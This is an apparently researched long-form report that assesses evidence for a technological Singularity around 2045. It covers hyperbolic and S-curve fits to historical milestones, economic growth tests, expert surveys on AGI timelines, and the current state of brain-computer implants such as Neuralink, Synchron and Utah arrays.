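Korotayev replotted Kurzweil's milestones as the number per year and found that y = 2.054/(2029 − t) fits them with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. For an exponential curve, Korotayev (2025) gives an R² of only 0.28 in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential and so overlooked a mathematical singularity in his own chart.

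Korotayev's best evidence that this is more than an accident is a second list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. It has 20 entries, shares no sources with Modis's and often disagrees with it about which events matter, yet its hyperbola becomes infinite in 2027, strikingly close to the date from Modis's list. However, Panov and Modis both compiled their lists around 2000, and hindsight from the same point in time would bias both singularities toward the same few decades.

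The near-perfect R² is also less impressive than it looks. Among the prehistoric milestones, the gap to the next event varies from about a third to three quarters of the time remaining until 2029, but differences of that size almost vanish on a chart that spans billions of years. Old milestones also barely help to date the singularity, because moving it by a century changes the expected rate at the time of the first burials, about 100,000 years ago, by only 0.1 percent. The date depends on the last few milestones. Applying Korotayev's equation separately to the gaps that follow the Renaissance, the Industrial Revolution, modern physics and the transistor puts the singularity in 2106, 2032, 2003 and 2042, respectively.

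Korotayev interprets the singular point in 2029 as a turning point rather than an explosion. He expects the pace of change to slow gradually afterward, much as population growth did. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* likewise describes a hyperbolic trend that is unlikely to continue. If the trend had continued, about five milestones on the scale of the Industrial Revolution would have occurred between 2000 and 2026, and another would be due roughly every 18 months. Modis counts one since 2000, the arrival of AI.

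### Modis's S-curves

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, the logistic function X = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Growth depends on both how much has already happened and how much room is left, so it is fastest in the middle and then slows. Modis believes this slowdown has more or less begun. Early on, an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, and the gap between them reaches 15 percent only when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling.

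Modis has tested an exponential curve against an S-curve for his milestone trend. His update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that the exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he saw none. The S-curve put the next two at around 2033 and 2078 (Modis, 2022). AI then advanced faster than he had expected. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) accepts AI as a milestone as important as the Internet and moves the next one to 2050–2052.

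Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years before the date from his S-curve. He concedes that choosing milestones is subjective but concludes that the rate of change is near its peak. His list doesn't show that rate declining yet, since the 28 years between the Internet and AI are the shortest gap on it. He expects the cluster around 2050 to include neuroscience and nanotechnology, the fields a merger would need, and to add less complexity than AI did.

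Modis's other S-curves show that a predicted ceiling can be unreliable. In 2005 he concluded that Internet use in the United States had reached its limit at 72 percent of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now use it. He is right that exponential growth has to end, but we can't conclude from this whether it will end before 2045.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

Economic data avoid the problem of choosing milestones. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asks whether the US economy shows the changes that should precede runaway growth, which he defines as growth above 20 percent a year. He notes that "the economy does not run on bits alone", so the answer depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace everything else.

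He first tests whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they did, the fastest-improving industries would come to dominate the economy. In data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, he finds a slight shift away from goods with fast-falling prices, which lowers growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The more important tests concern production. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If it is above 1 for computers and workers, computers account for a growing share of production, and since computers help produce more computers, growth speeds up without limit. In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25 and technology improves by 10 percent a year. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Output then follows a double exponential,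 as in Kurzweil's model, but never becomes infinite. Nordhaus looks for six signs of this process.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the US data show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
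| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology makes up more of all capital | Its share is rising, though that of computers has slipped | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Industries outside information technology show hidden gains | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the published version of the study, Nordhaus concludes that the Singularity is not near. His tests are good evidence that runaway growth had not begun by about 2015, but much weaker evidence about 2045. He gets his figure of 100 years by extending the rise in capital's share in a straight line, but the hypothesis he is testing is that such trends accelerate. The elasticity can also change. He observes that output per pilot doubles when an airplane needs one pilot instead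 of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none. AI that can do a whole job therefore has a different effect from software that helps a worker do it, and his data come from a period when very little AI could do a whole job.

### Harder ideas and artificial researchers

Growth could also run away if new ideas made further ideas easier to find. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found the opposite in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). By the time of their study, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the US economy, the growth in output from a given research effort, had fallen by an average of more than 5 percent a year since the 1930s. Growth held up because the number of researchers kept rising. These findings directly challenge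 Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

The main reply is that the number of researchers may soon stop depending on the number of people. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers whether the world economy could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. He starts from an apparent conflict between the accelerating growth of world output over the past 10,000 years and the steady growth rate of output per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years.

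He explains both through population. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) describes this break as the cancellation of von Foerster's singularity and suggests that AI could revive it by turning money into researchers. A company can use its profits to buy chips and run more copies of an AI model much sooner than a new generation of scientists could grow up.

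The prospect of AI doing research is the strongest reason to expect growth to depart from its recent trend, and it is more plausible now that AI models are proving open conjectures in mathematics. Even if research productivity kept falling, progress would accelerate if the supply of AI researchers grew fast enough. But productivity falls as researchers use up the easier ideas, and a larger research force would use them up sooner, so the decline is not fixed at 5 percent a year. Whether growth becomes hyperbolic, exponential or something slower depends on which effect is stronger, and no one has enough data yet on an economy in which AI does most of the research.

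### What a fitted curve can say about a date

Von Foerster's margin of 5.5 years covered only the scatter of the population estimates around his equation, not the possibility that the equation would stop applying, as it later did. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with its singularity around 2100 also matches the population data reasonably well, if k is 1.17 instead of 0.99. S-curves fitted to population can also give very different results. Modis's fit to the data since 1900 levels off at about nine billion people, while his fit to the past 2,000 years levels off at 1.75 trillion.

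Von Foerster's group defended their date by calculating that Charlemagne, using the same equation and the evidence of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This convergence showed only that the same process had operated for all those centuries, and nobody could have used it to predict that families were about to have fewer children.

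A fitted curve is therefore most useful for noticing that a trend has changed, as the population growth rate did in the 1960s. It can be used to predict a date only if there is a separate reason to think the process behind it will continue. For runaway technological progress, the best candidate for such a process is AI that does research. The curves in this section are based almost entirely on data from a time without such AI, and none of them measures progress toward a human-machine merger.

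## What AI researchers and forecasters expect

Several organizations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters when machines will be able to do people's work, including research. Their answers are relevant to the first of Kurzweil's three requirements, AI that surpasses people. In the latest round of the best-known series of surveys, researchers gave 2042 in answer to one question and 2098 in answer to another that means almost the same thing, though writers often quote a single date from these surveys.

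### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It invites everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI venues, mostly conferences. It covered only NeurIPS and ICML through 2022 and has covered six venues since. Grace explains in *FAQ* (2025) that AI Impacts described the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents about $50 so that people with strong opinions about the dangers of AI would not dominate the sample. Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions.

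The main survey question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) is about high-level machine intelligence, defined as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They are to consider what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

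AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one of two ways of giving dates. Half say how many years it will take for the probability of a milestone to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The others say how probable the milestone is within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the respondents who gave years put the 50 percent point in 2040, and those who gave probabilities put it in 2057. Fixed periods also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. People with settled beliefs would give matching answers whichever way they were asked. Kurzweil's 2045 lies between the two 2023 dates, so he could have looked too cautious in a survey that asked only for years and too bold in one that asked only for probabilities.

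To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, using the gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times. The curve Fᵢ(t) gives the probability, according to respondent i, that the milestone will have arrived by year t. They then average the curves of all n respondents:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

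The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent, and it may not be a year that many respondents had in mind. Suppose one researcher is nearly certain that machines will reach the milestone by 2040 and another is nearly certain that they won't before 2080. Their average stays at about 50 percent for the 40 years in between, although neither ever thinks the odds are even. The choice of method therefore matters, and Tom Adamczewski has reanalyzed the 2023 answers with several changes to the method. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces his report and the code he released so that others can try their own methods.

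### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey round in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table compares the round's main dates, as reported by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.hu, with those of earlier rounds. Each date is the year in which the combined probability reaches 50 percent.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task | Machines can do every occupation | Gap in years |
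|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the drop came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Portfolio.hu gives 2059 for the 2022 round.

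The researchers' shorter-term predictions changed much less between 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts also asks about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and 32 of these questions were the same in both years. The expected dates for these tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier and the date when it could do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. If respondents had worked out the long-range dates from the steps leading to them, these changes would probably have been closer in size. The long-range dates seem to depend more on a general impression of how fast the field is moving. ChatGPT may have been a good reason to revise that impression, but it is too imprecise to be a good basis for choosing between 2042 and 2047.

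AI Impacts also estimated the date indirectly, by asking researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. If each area continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human-level performance 19 years after 2023. This is close to the researchers' direct estimate of 24 years for every task, but far from their estimate of 93 years for every occupation.

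### The 56-year gap

The question about occupations defines full automation of labor as the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Because occupations consist of tasks, this milestone should arrive at about the same time as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply. If machines can do everything involved in surgery better and more cheaply than surgeons, including deciding when to operate and handling emergencies, little of the job is left for a human surgeon. Yet in every round, researchers have put full automation of labor at least 56 years after the milestone for tasks.

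Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations get different answers. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so a difference between the two groups of respondents is an unlikely explanation. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues undisrupted. Respondents who get the question about occupations must first estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. Considering specific occupations first may correct a real error, since it is easy to say "every task" without picturing the hardest ones. It may also make the final estimate too late, because respondents have just been thinking about an occupation they consider especially hard to automate.

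For the earlier milestone, AI Impacts asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes that milestone as machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person. Under this weaker definition, it would make sense to expect full automation decades later, so the gap between the two forecasts looks more reasonable than it is.

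The inconsistency limits what anyone can conclude from these dates. The large sample gives a precise estimate of the average answer to each question, but a different wording changes that answer by more than half a century. One date, 2042, is three years earlier than Kurzweil's 2045, and the other, 2098, is 53 years later. Anyone who cites the survey in support of 2045 is relying on the question that produced the 2042 date, while people who cite it against 2045 are probably relying on the question that produced 2098.

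### Who answers

The response rate for AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers fell from 17 percent in 2022 to 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. In 2024, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. These rates are not unusual. Grace cites an analysis that puts the expected response rate at about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a comparable recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4 percent.

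A low response rate distorts the result only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts checked for some differences in 2023 and found that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A more representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This suggests that few were enthusiasts for the subject, but it also means that most had not studied the question closely.

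The survey probably includes too few people from the companies that build the most advanced models. AI Impacts itself thinks so, according to Portfolio.hu, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it samples from. Their employees know about unreleased systems and may well expect earlier dates, though many also have a financial interest in fast progress. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. A survey taken now would probably give an earlier date than 2042.

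### What has happened to the shorter forecasts

Some of the survey's shorter-term predictions can already be checked. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which they expected in the 2040s at the earliest. AI models did both mathematical tasks in 2026. The researchers were wrong by about two decades on a subject many of them work with every day.

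Earlier forecasts were sometimes too optimistic. AI Impacts had asked about 18 of the tasks in 2016, and by the later rounds researchers had moved 15 of those dates later and three earlier. Over the same years, their forecast for when machines could do every task moved earlier, even as they became less optimistic about many individual tasks.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not forecasting, and that individual answers differ so much that most must be wrong. They reply that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. That is true when the errors are independent and cancel out, but people in the field see the same new models and read the same news, so they will share many errors. Grace's better defense is that governments and companies have to act on some view of the future, and informed guesses are better than unstated ones.

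### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey, conducted between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

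For this wave, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote to the same report describes a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, which is a higher standard of skill. Unlike AI Impacts' milestones, this definition leaves out physical work, such as wiring a house.

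The institute summarizes the result as a median forecast of 2050, but that date is conditional. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 percent. They then gave a year on the assumption that this would happen. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. By a rough calculation that includes the 20 percent chance of no such agreement before 2100, the experts' overall probability of AGI is about 30 percent by 2045 and reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047.

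Forecasters answering this question are also predicting the panel's opinion rather than the arrival of AGI itself. This provides a clear way to settle the question, but panelists may be slow to agree that a system meets the definition, and the forecast date would then be later than AGI's arrival.

An earlier LEAP question caused confusion for a related reason. It described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of rapid progress, and asked what share of panelists would say that reality most resembled each. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose the rapid scenario. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to an update under *Introducing LEAP*. The two statements can be very different, because an expert who is sure that exactly 23 percent of the panel will choose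 the rapid scenario would give the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77 percent chance that no one will.

LEAP's short-term forecasts also suggest that experts have underestimated the pace of recent progress. One question concerned the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The research group METR measures this, and its figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had already occurred. For tasks of eight hours or more, the experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. The superforecasters' date looks more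 accurate, though both may be too late.

### Forecasting platforms and newer polls

Forecasting platforms tend to produce earlier dates than the surveys. On Metaculus, where anyone can submit a prediction, the median year for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to a comparison by Grace and colleagues. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave 2043 in 2023. Among individual researchers of AI risk, Ajeya Cotra gave 2040 in 2022 and Holden Karnofsky gave 2060 in 2021. Some of these forecasts are for AGI and others are for "transformative" AI, which changes the economy profoundly but doesn't have to match people at everything.

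The same comparison shows even larger differences between forecasts calculated from explicit models. A model that estimates the necessary computing power from biological brains gives 2052, while one that counts the insights still needed gives a date after 3000. Explicit models make assumptions easier to examine, but their results still depend on those assumptions just as much.

By October 2026, a substantial minority of researchers thought AGI had already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22 percent said such a system exists, 24 percent expected one within two years and 19 percent in three to five years, so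 about two thirds thought AGI would exist by 2031. Yet 52 percent said reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, so some of them must expect that breakthrough soon.

With 103 respondents, random variation could move the 22 percent by about eight points either way, but chance cannot explain the difference between this poll and LEAP's conditional median of 2050. The Cybernews definition is much less demanding, and a system can meet it while performing worse than a good professional in many occupations. Progress between May and October may account for some of the difference, and the two polls surveyed different people. These results fit the view that AI already does a great deal of intellectual work very well but is decades away from being able to do every job. Because few of the respondents answered under both definitions, the results also fit a much faster path.

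### Questions about superintelligence

Machines could do every task better than people without technology changing too fast to follow, so none of the dates so far is for the Singularity. AI Impacts asks about such rapid change separately, on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence has arrived.

One survey question describes an argument for an intelligence explosion in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29 percent of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21 percent thought the odds about even, and 50 percent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

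Two other questions ask what will have happened 2 and 30 years after machines can do every task. The median answers in 2023 were:

| Development | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people in all professions | 10% | 60% |

If machines could do every task by 2042, these answers would imply a 10 percent chance of vastly superior AI by 2044 and a 60 percent chance by 2072. Treating 2042 as the researchers' date for the Singularity therefore leaves out what the same series of surveys found about how long the next step would take. The researchers may be underestimating how fast that step would be, as they underestimated AI in mathematics. Still, their answers support a long transition better than a sudden one.

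Forecasters also give fairly low odds to a smaller acceleration in the near future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median specialist in AI forecasting gave 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, so they still thought this threefold acceleration unlikely.

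Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were more inclined to treat an intelligence explosion as the natural result of automating their own work. They used "singularity", "takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" to mean much the same thing, and all but two were comfortable discussing the idea. They disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. In the Cybernews poll, 26 percent said AI can already improve itself with little human help, but only 6 percent said superintelligence exists. Many researchers therefore seem to think self-improvement can begin without an immediate explosion.

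LEAP's question closest to a Singularity uses a scale of technological impact devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 35 percent chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24 percent chance of level 9 and an 11 percent chance of level 10. Superforecasters put the chance of level 10 at 8.5 percent. Both groups had raised their overall estimates since the summer of 2025. Most of these experts expect AI's effects to be smaller than level 10, though an 11 percent chance of change on that scale within 14 years is remarkable.

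### 8,590 predictions and a meeting at Stanford

Some of the evidence cited for a Singularity date is much weaker. The technology research site AIMultiple bases its estimate on 8,590 predictions, which sounds more authoritative than any single survey. The total must combine different sources, since AI Impacts' four survey rounds add up to only 5,448 respondents, with any repeat participants counted each time. Combining predictions also doesn't resolve differences in definition. If half of a sample answered the question about tasks and the other half answered the one about occupations, the average would depend on the mix and would not be a forecast of either milestone.

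Writers on the Singularity also cite a small survey by Emerj, an AI research and advisory company. The small sample is a problem, as it is in the Cybernews poll, but a larger one would not help much if respondents disagreed about what "Singularity" means, as Vinge, Kurzweil and the executives of 2026 do.

Kurzweil often mentions a meeting at Stanford University at which, by his account, AI experts agreed that human-level AI would take about a century. He tells the story to show how far expert opinion has moved toward his 2029 date. His account is plausible, since as late as 2016 the median answer in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* for the full automation of labor was 100 years. But the same survey gave 45 years for machines that could do every task, so "a century" is hard to interpret without the exact question. His recollection also doesn't establish who was there or how many of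 them agreed. Even if it is accurate, it shows only that some experts were too pessimistic about AI.

### No question about merger

None of the questions reported from the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP's eighth wave or the Cybernews poll is about whether people will connect their brains to computers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all of its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the earlier rounds probably didn't cover the topic either. The closest is LEAP's question about how AI will affect human thinking. Nearly 73 percent of its experts expect AI to make people better at solving problems over the next 20 years, but a person can get that benefit from a chatbot on a phone.

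AI Impacts' main question excludes merger because it concerns "unaided machines". A person thinking with the help of an implant would not count, however capable. If merged people kept up with AI, they could delay the milestone, because machines would have to outperform them too. Respondents are also told to consider feasibility instead of adoption, so the question leaves out Kurzweil's third requirement, that a large share of people use the technology.

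## How brain implants work and how far they are from a merger

The surveys don't cover the brain link, so the evidence about it has to come from the devices. Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, counted about 26 users of Neuralink's implant in November 2026, all with severe disabilities, and 15 people with Synchron's. No such implant was on the US market at the time. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 with much wider use in mind, but so far its implant only detects how a paralyzed person is trying to move their muscles and passes the command to a computer.

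### From a neuron to a cursor

Neurons communicate by firing electrical pulses, called spikes, that last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode very close to a neuron registers a spike as a tiny change in voltage. An amplifier enlarges the signal, and a converter turns it into numbers.

*How different immersive environments affect intracortical brain computer interfaces* gives the settings for one research system. Its two participants, both men with spinal cord injuries, each had two Utah arrays, which are small silicon chips covered in electrodes (96 per chip here), in the part of the brain that controls movement. The equipment measured the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and filtered out the slower waves. The software counted a spike whenever the voltage crossed a threshold of 4.25 times its typical size, then added up the spikes in each 20-millisecond period.

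This procedure throws away most of the data. The 192 electrodes produce about 5.8 million measurements a second, which the software reduces to 9,600 counts. The software doesn't identify which neuron fired, so a count may combine signals from several cells.

A program called a decoder turns the counts into movement. The simplest decoders compute v = Wx + b, where x is the list of 192 counts, v is the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed, W is a table of weights and b is a constant. To find the weights, engineers ask the user to imagine following a moving target, and then they choose the values that best reproduce the target's motion. An electrode that registers more spikes when the user intends to move right gets a positive weight for rightward speed. Practical decoders also smooth the result over time, and many use neural networks. The user and the decoder both learn as the user watches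 the cursor and corrects its errors.

Engineers can do all this without knowing how the brain represents a thought, because they need only a reliable statistical relationship between spikes and intended movement.

### From attempted speech to words

Decoding speech takes a few more steps. Casey Harrell, a man with the motor neuron disease ALS, has four arrays, with a total of 256 electrodes, in the brain area that coordinates speech. When he tries to speak, the system estimates which phonemes, or units of sound, he is attempting and assembles them into words. A computer then reads the words aloud. In a 2024 study, it used a voice modeled on old recordings of him speaking.

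According to OKdiario's *Casey Harrell, 47 años y con ELA, sobre el implante cerebral*, Harrell's brain implant reached 99.6 percent accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary with half an hour of training data. It later exceeded 99 percent in controlled tests with 125,000 words. Harrell used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years and produced nearly two million words, averaging 56 a minute. He judged 92 percent of the sentences correct or nearly so, which is probably a better guide to everyday performance than the controlled tests. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he had previously managed 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters and 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse.

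The most impressive result for any device discussed here is an eightfold gain in speed at home without a technician. But the electrodes pick up commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat. Harrell still composes his sentences as he always did, and the implant replaces the last stage of speaking them.

Paradromics, another implant company, is trying to read brain activity that is closer to thought. Its first trial participant is a 68-year-old woman from Michigan whose disease makes her speech hard to understand. News India Times' *She lost her voice* reports that researchers can tell from her brain activity whether she is trying to speak, imagining speaking or listening. Matt Angle, who runs the company, told Forlini that future implants could go "cognitively upstream from language" and detect what a hungry person wants to eat before the person puts it into words.

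Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a word can be active in the brain because someone is reading it silently or has decided not to say it. A system that detects more of this activity also picks up more words the user never meant to express, so the user still has to select or confirm the right one. Better prediction can reduce the number of confirmations, but removing them entirely would let the system output words the user hasn't approved.

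### Writing information into the brain

A merger in the strict sense also needs signals to travel from the computer to the brain. Two widely used kinds of implant already do this. Cochlear implants, which date from the 1960s, turn sound into electrical pulses that stimulate the auditory nerve, outside the brain. Deep brain stimulation sends pulses to a region inside the brain, for example to reduce the tremors of Parkinson's disease. NDTV's *Why Brain Implants Are More Than A Sci-Fi Fantasy* notes that specialists generally consider deep brain stimulation a simpler technology than a BCI. It changes how a brain circuit behaves without sending it information.

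Brain implants can also produce a crude form of artificial vision. A small current through an electrode in the visual cortex makes a person see a spot of light, called a phosphene, and several electrodes together can produce a simple pattern. A 96-channel array in a person covers only about three degrees of the visual field, less than the width of two thumbs at arm's length. *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys* reports that researchers have used a 1,024-channel system in monkeys, but it is not known whether this larger system would suit blind people.

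Writing information into the brain is harder than reading it out, for two reasons. First, a decoder can work from a sample of neurons because many carry overlapping information, and combining their signals reduces the noise. But current from an electrode spreads to all the neurons around it, including some with different roles, which blurs the message. Second, engineers have to know what to write. They know roughly where a phosphene will appear because neighboring places in the visual cortex correspond to neighboring points in the visual field, but nobody has found a comparable map for an argument or an equation.

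The brain might solve the second problem by learning. People with cochlear implants learn to understand speech from a much poorer signal than a healthy ear provides, and nobody had to decipher the brain's code for words first. This is the best reason to think that a two-way link could work without a full theory of the neocortex. But cochlear implants use a channel that already carries sound, and Vinge considered adding a new channel far harder. Users would also need time to learn to think with the device, much as people learn a language.

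Jiang is skeptical about instant skills in particular. A pianist's ability depends on hand size, muscle strength and years of correcting errors by ear. Copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's cortex to another's would work only if all of these matched. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice, but that would be far less than downloading a skill. Jiang sets aside the question of factual knowledge.

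### Threads, stents and arrays

The main devices differ in how close they get to neurons and how much surgery they require. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair. A robot inserts the threads into the cortex through an opening in the skull, avoiding blood vessels. Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube like the stents that hold arteries open. A doctor guides it from the jugular vein in the neck to a vein beside the motor cortex, where it records through the vein's wall. Surface arrays rest on the brain or its outer membrane.

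| Device | Electrodes | How it gets in | Longest record | Performance in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah arrays | 64 or 96 per array | Open surgery | 7.3 years | 56 words a minute (speech) |
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | Robot, through an opening in the skull | First user since January 2024 | 8 bits per second with a cursor; up to 40 words a minute |
| Paradromics Connexus | More than 400 | Open surgery, with a wire to the chest | Four years, in two sheep | First speech tests |
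| Synchron Stentrode | 16 in the first version, fewer in the second | Through the jugular vein | More than five years | Selecting items, typing and messaging |
| Precision Neuroscience film | 1,024 | Laid on the surface of the brain | The FDA allows 30 days | Short-term recording during hospital care |

The best evidence on durability comes from BrainGate, a group of US trials that began using Utah arrays in people in 2004. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) reviewed 20 arrays in 14 people. According to Infobae's summary, *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026), an average of 35.6 percent of electrodes picked up single neurons, and this share fell by only seven percentage points over the recording period. Of the 14 arrays tested for decoding movement, 11 remained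 useful throughout. Three of the 20 arrays lost much of their signal in the first year. The BrainGate team was reviewing its own trials and had no comparison group, but two decades of data strongly suggest that electrodes in the brain don't always fail quickly.

The same study found that decoding improves roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 100 electrodes to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The study measured cursor control, and other uses may scale differently.

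Neuralink's first user, Noland Arbaugh, lost control of his cursor some weeks after surgery in 2024 because several threads had slipped out of his brain. The company restored his control by changing how the software interpreted the remaining signals. In June 2026, according to Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua đưa máy tính vào não người*, Neuralink announced its first implantation that left the brain's protective membrane, the dura, in place.

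Synchron has accepted weaker signals in exchange for easier surgery. Endovascular Today reports that the median time to put the device in position was 20 minutes in the company's six-person US study. In Synchron's earlier Australian study, the signals had an average bandwidth of 233 hertz. This figure describes the range of frequencies the electrodes picked up and doesn't directly measure how much a user can communicate. A later analysis of ten users found that the signal was stronger when the electrodes covered more of the main motor area, but doctors can only put them where there is a suitable vein.

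### Trials and approvals in late 2026

On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to begin LINK, a trial in people severely paralyzed by ALS. A pivotal trial can provide the main evidence for an application to sell a device, and LINK is the first in the United States for an implantable BCI. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) quotes the company's figure of more than 30 participants so far, slightly above Forlini's count from a few days earlier.

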